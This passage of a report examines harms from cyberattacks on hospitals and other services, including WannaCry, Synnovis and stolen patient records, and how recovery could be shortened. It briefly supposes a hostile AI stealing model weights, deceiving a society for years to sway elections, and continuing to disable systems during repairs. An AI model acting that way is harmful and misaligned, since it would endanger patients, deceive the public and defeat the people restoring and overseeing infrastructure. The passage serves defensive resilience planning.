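The effect on neighbouring hospitals is also unclear. They took in most of the displaced patients, and Neprash and colleagues found no detectable rise in deaths there. But Straw and colleagues describe a study of hospitals near one victim, where the share of cardiac arrest patients who survived without serious brain damage fell from 40% to 4.5% during the attack. That study covers far fewer patients, so chance may explain part of the fall. Both results could be right if delays mainly harm the few patients who need treatment within minutes. None of this research covers an attack on every hospital in a region, which would leave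 no neighbours to take the patients.

In June 2024, criminals attacked Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for London hospitals, and disrupted more than 10,000 appointments. According to the BBC, a hospital trust later said that a long wait for a blood test result was one of several factors in a patient's death. Claims Journal's *Cyberattack on UK Health Firm Contributed to Patient Death* (2025) calls this the first case in which health officials publicly confirmed a link between a cyberattack and a patient's death.

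WannaCry, a program that spread through British hospitals in 2017, seems to have done less harm. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) found that infected hospitals admitted about 6% fewer patients a day, but found no difference in deaths in emergency departments. *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality* found that affected hospitals scored worse on an index of deaths for the whole of 2017. But an attack lasting about a week is unlikely to have had much effect on a full-year score, and hospitals with outdated computers may have had other problems.

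### Stolen secrets

A company can change a stolen password in minutes, and a bank can issue a new card, but a person's medical history and fingerprints can't be replaced. In 2015, the US government's personnel office disclosed that hackers had taken background-check data on 21.5 million people, along with 5.6 million people's fingerprints.

Paying a data thief doesn't restore secrecy, because the thief can keep a copy. After the owner of Change Healthcare paid a ransom in 2024, a second criminal group said it had the stolen data and published samples. The same problem would arise if an AI stole the weights of a powerful model.

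Compensation may help people whose private records are published, but it doesn't undo the exposure. Straw and colleagues describe how criminals stole nude photographs of breast cancer patients from Lehigh Valley, an American hospital network, and published them. The network agreed in 2024 to pay $65 million to settle a lawsuit. Straw and colleagues also link the theft of therapy notes from the Vastaamo clinics in Finland to a patient's suicide.

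### Lost trust and false beliefs

People may stop using a service even after it works again. Straw and colleagues found Reddit posts from patients who had given up therapy because they feared someone would steal their records. The posts show that this happens, but not how often, and the researchers could not check the stories.

Trust can also recover. In 2017, Estonia learned of a flaw in about 760,000 of its electronic identity cards, which people use to bank and vote online. The government told the public, suspended the cards' digital functions and replaced the faulty software. In the next parliamentary election, in 2019, 44% of voters cast their ballots online, compared with 32% in the local elections just after the announcement. But nobody is known to have exploited the flaw, so this is weak evidence that trust would recover after a successful attack.

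False beliefs may outlast a correction. In one series of experiments, people read that flammable materials in a cupboard had caused a warehouse fire, then read that the cupboard had been empty. Many still mentioned the materials when they explained the fire. But most of the effect of an AI's political arguments fades within months. Psychologists have mostly studied single claims, and there is hardly any evidence on whether a society could recover from years of deliberate deception by an AI. Even if it could, it might not be able to reverse the elections or wars that the deception had influenced.

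### When the attacker is still active

An AI might keep attacking while people repair the damage, unlike a fire or a faulty update. Suppose 10,000 systems are down, engineers can restore 5,000 a day, and the outage costs $5 million a day. Without further attacks, recovery would take two days and cost $10 million. If the AI disabled another 4,000 systems a day, the engineers would gain only 1,000 a day, so recovery would take 10 days and cost $50 million. If it could disable 5,000 a day, they would never finish.

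Engineers therefore need to find out how the attacker got in and close that route before they reconnect anything. This delays the first repairs but may shorten the whole recovery. Gruetzemacher suggests that after an AI incident, data centres should restart in a limited "safe mode" until staff confirm that the threat is gone.

The delay also causes harm, because services stay off while people search for the AI. Gruetzemacher proposes using drastic measures only when the damage from the AI is about as large as the damage the measures would cause. Officials would have to estimate both amounts of damage during the crisis, with little experience of doing so.

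### Preparations that shorten recovery

For computer systems, the most useful preparation is probably to keep a backup that the attacker can't reach, have spare machines ready, and regularly practice restoring the backup. The British Library had a backup but not the machines to restore it to. Ireland's experience suggests that a working decryption key is a poor substitute for these measures.

Limiting how many systems fail together may reduce losses more than speeding up recovery. In the simple formula, halving either the recovery time or the number of failures halves the loss. But if the same engineers repair every system, halving the number of failures also halves the recovery time, so the loss falls to a quarter. Companies can limit simultaneous failures by separating their networks and releasing updates in stages.

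Restoring physical equipment requires spare parts and staff who can work by hand. Hospitals also need paper records of current treatment. Straw and colleagues report that when their systems failed, some clinicians had to reconstruct chemotherapy doses from memory and risked giving patients toxic amounts.

For a national emergency, Gruetzemacher prioritizes reserves of food, medicine and backup power. These would also make leaders more willing to shut down infrastructure if necessary, because fewer people would die from the shutdown. Gruetzemacher adds that the reserves might deter an AI from attacking, but this is speculative because it assumes the AI would plan far ahead and expect people to carry out the shutdown.

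None of these preparations makes stolen data secret again. Organisations can reduce this harm only before a theft, by protecting their records better and deleting those they no longer need.
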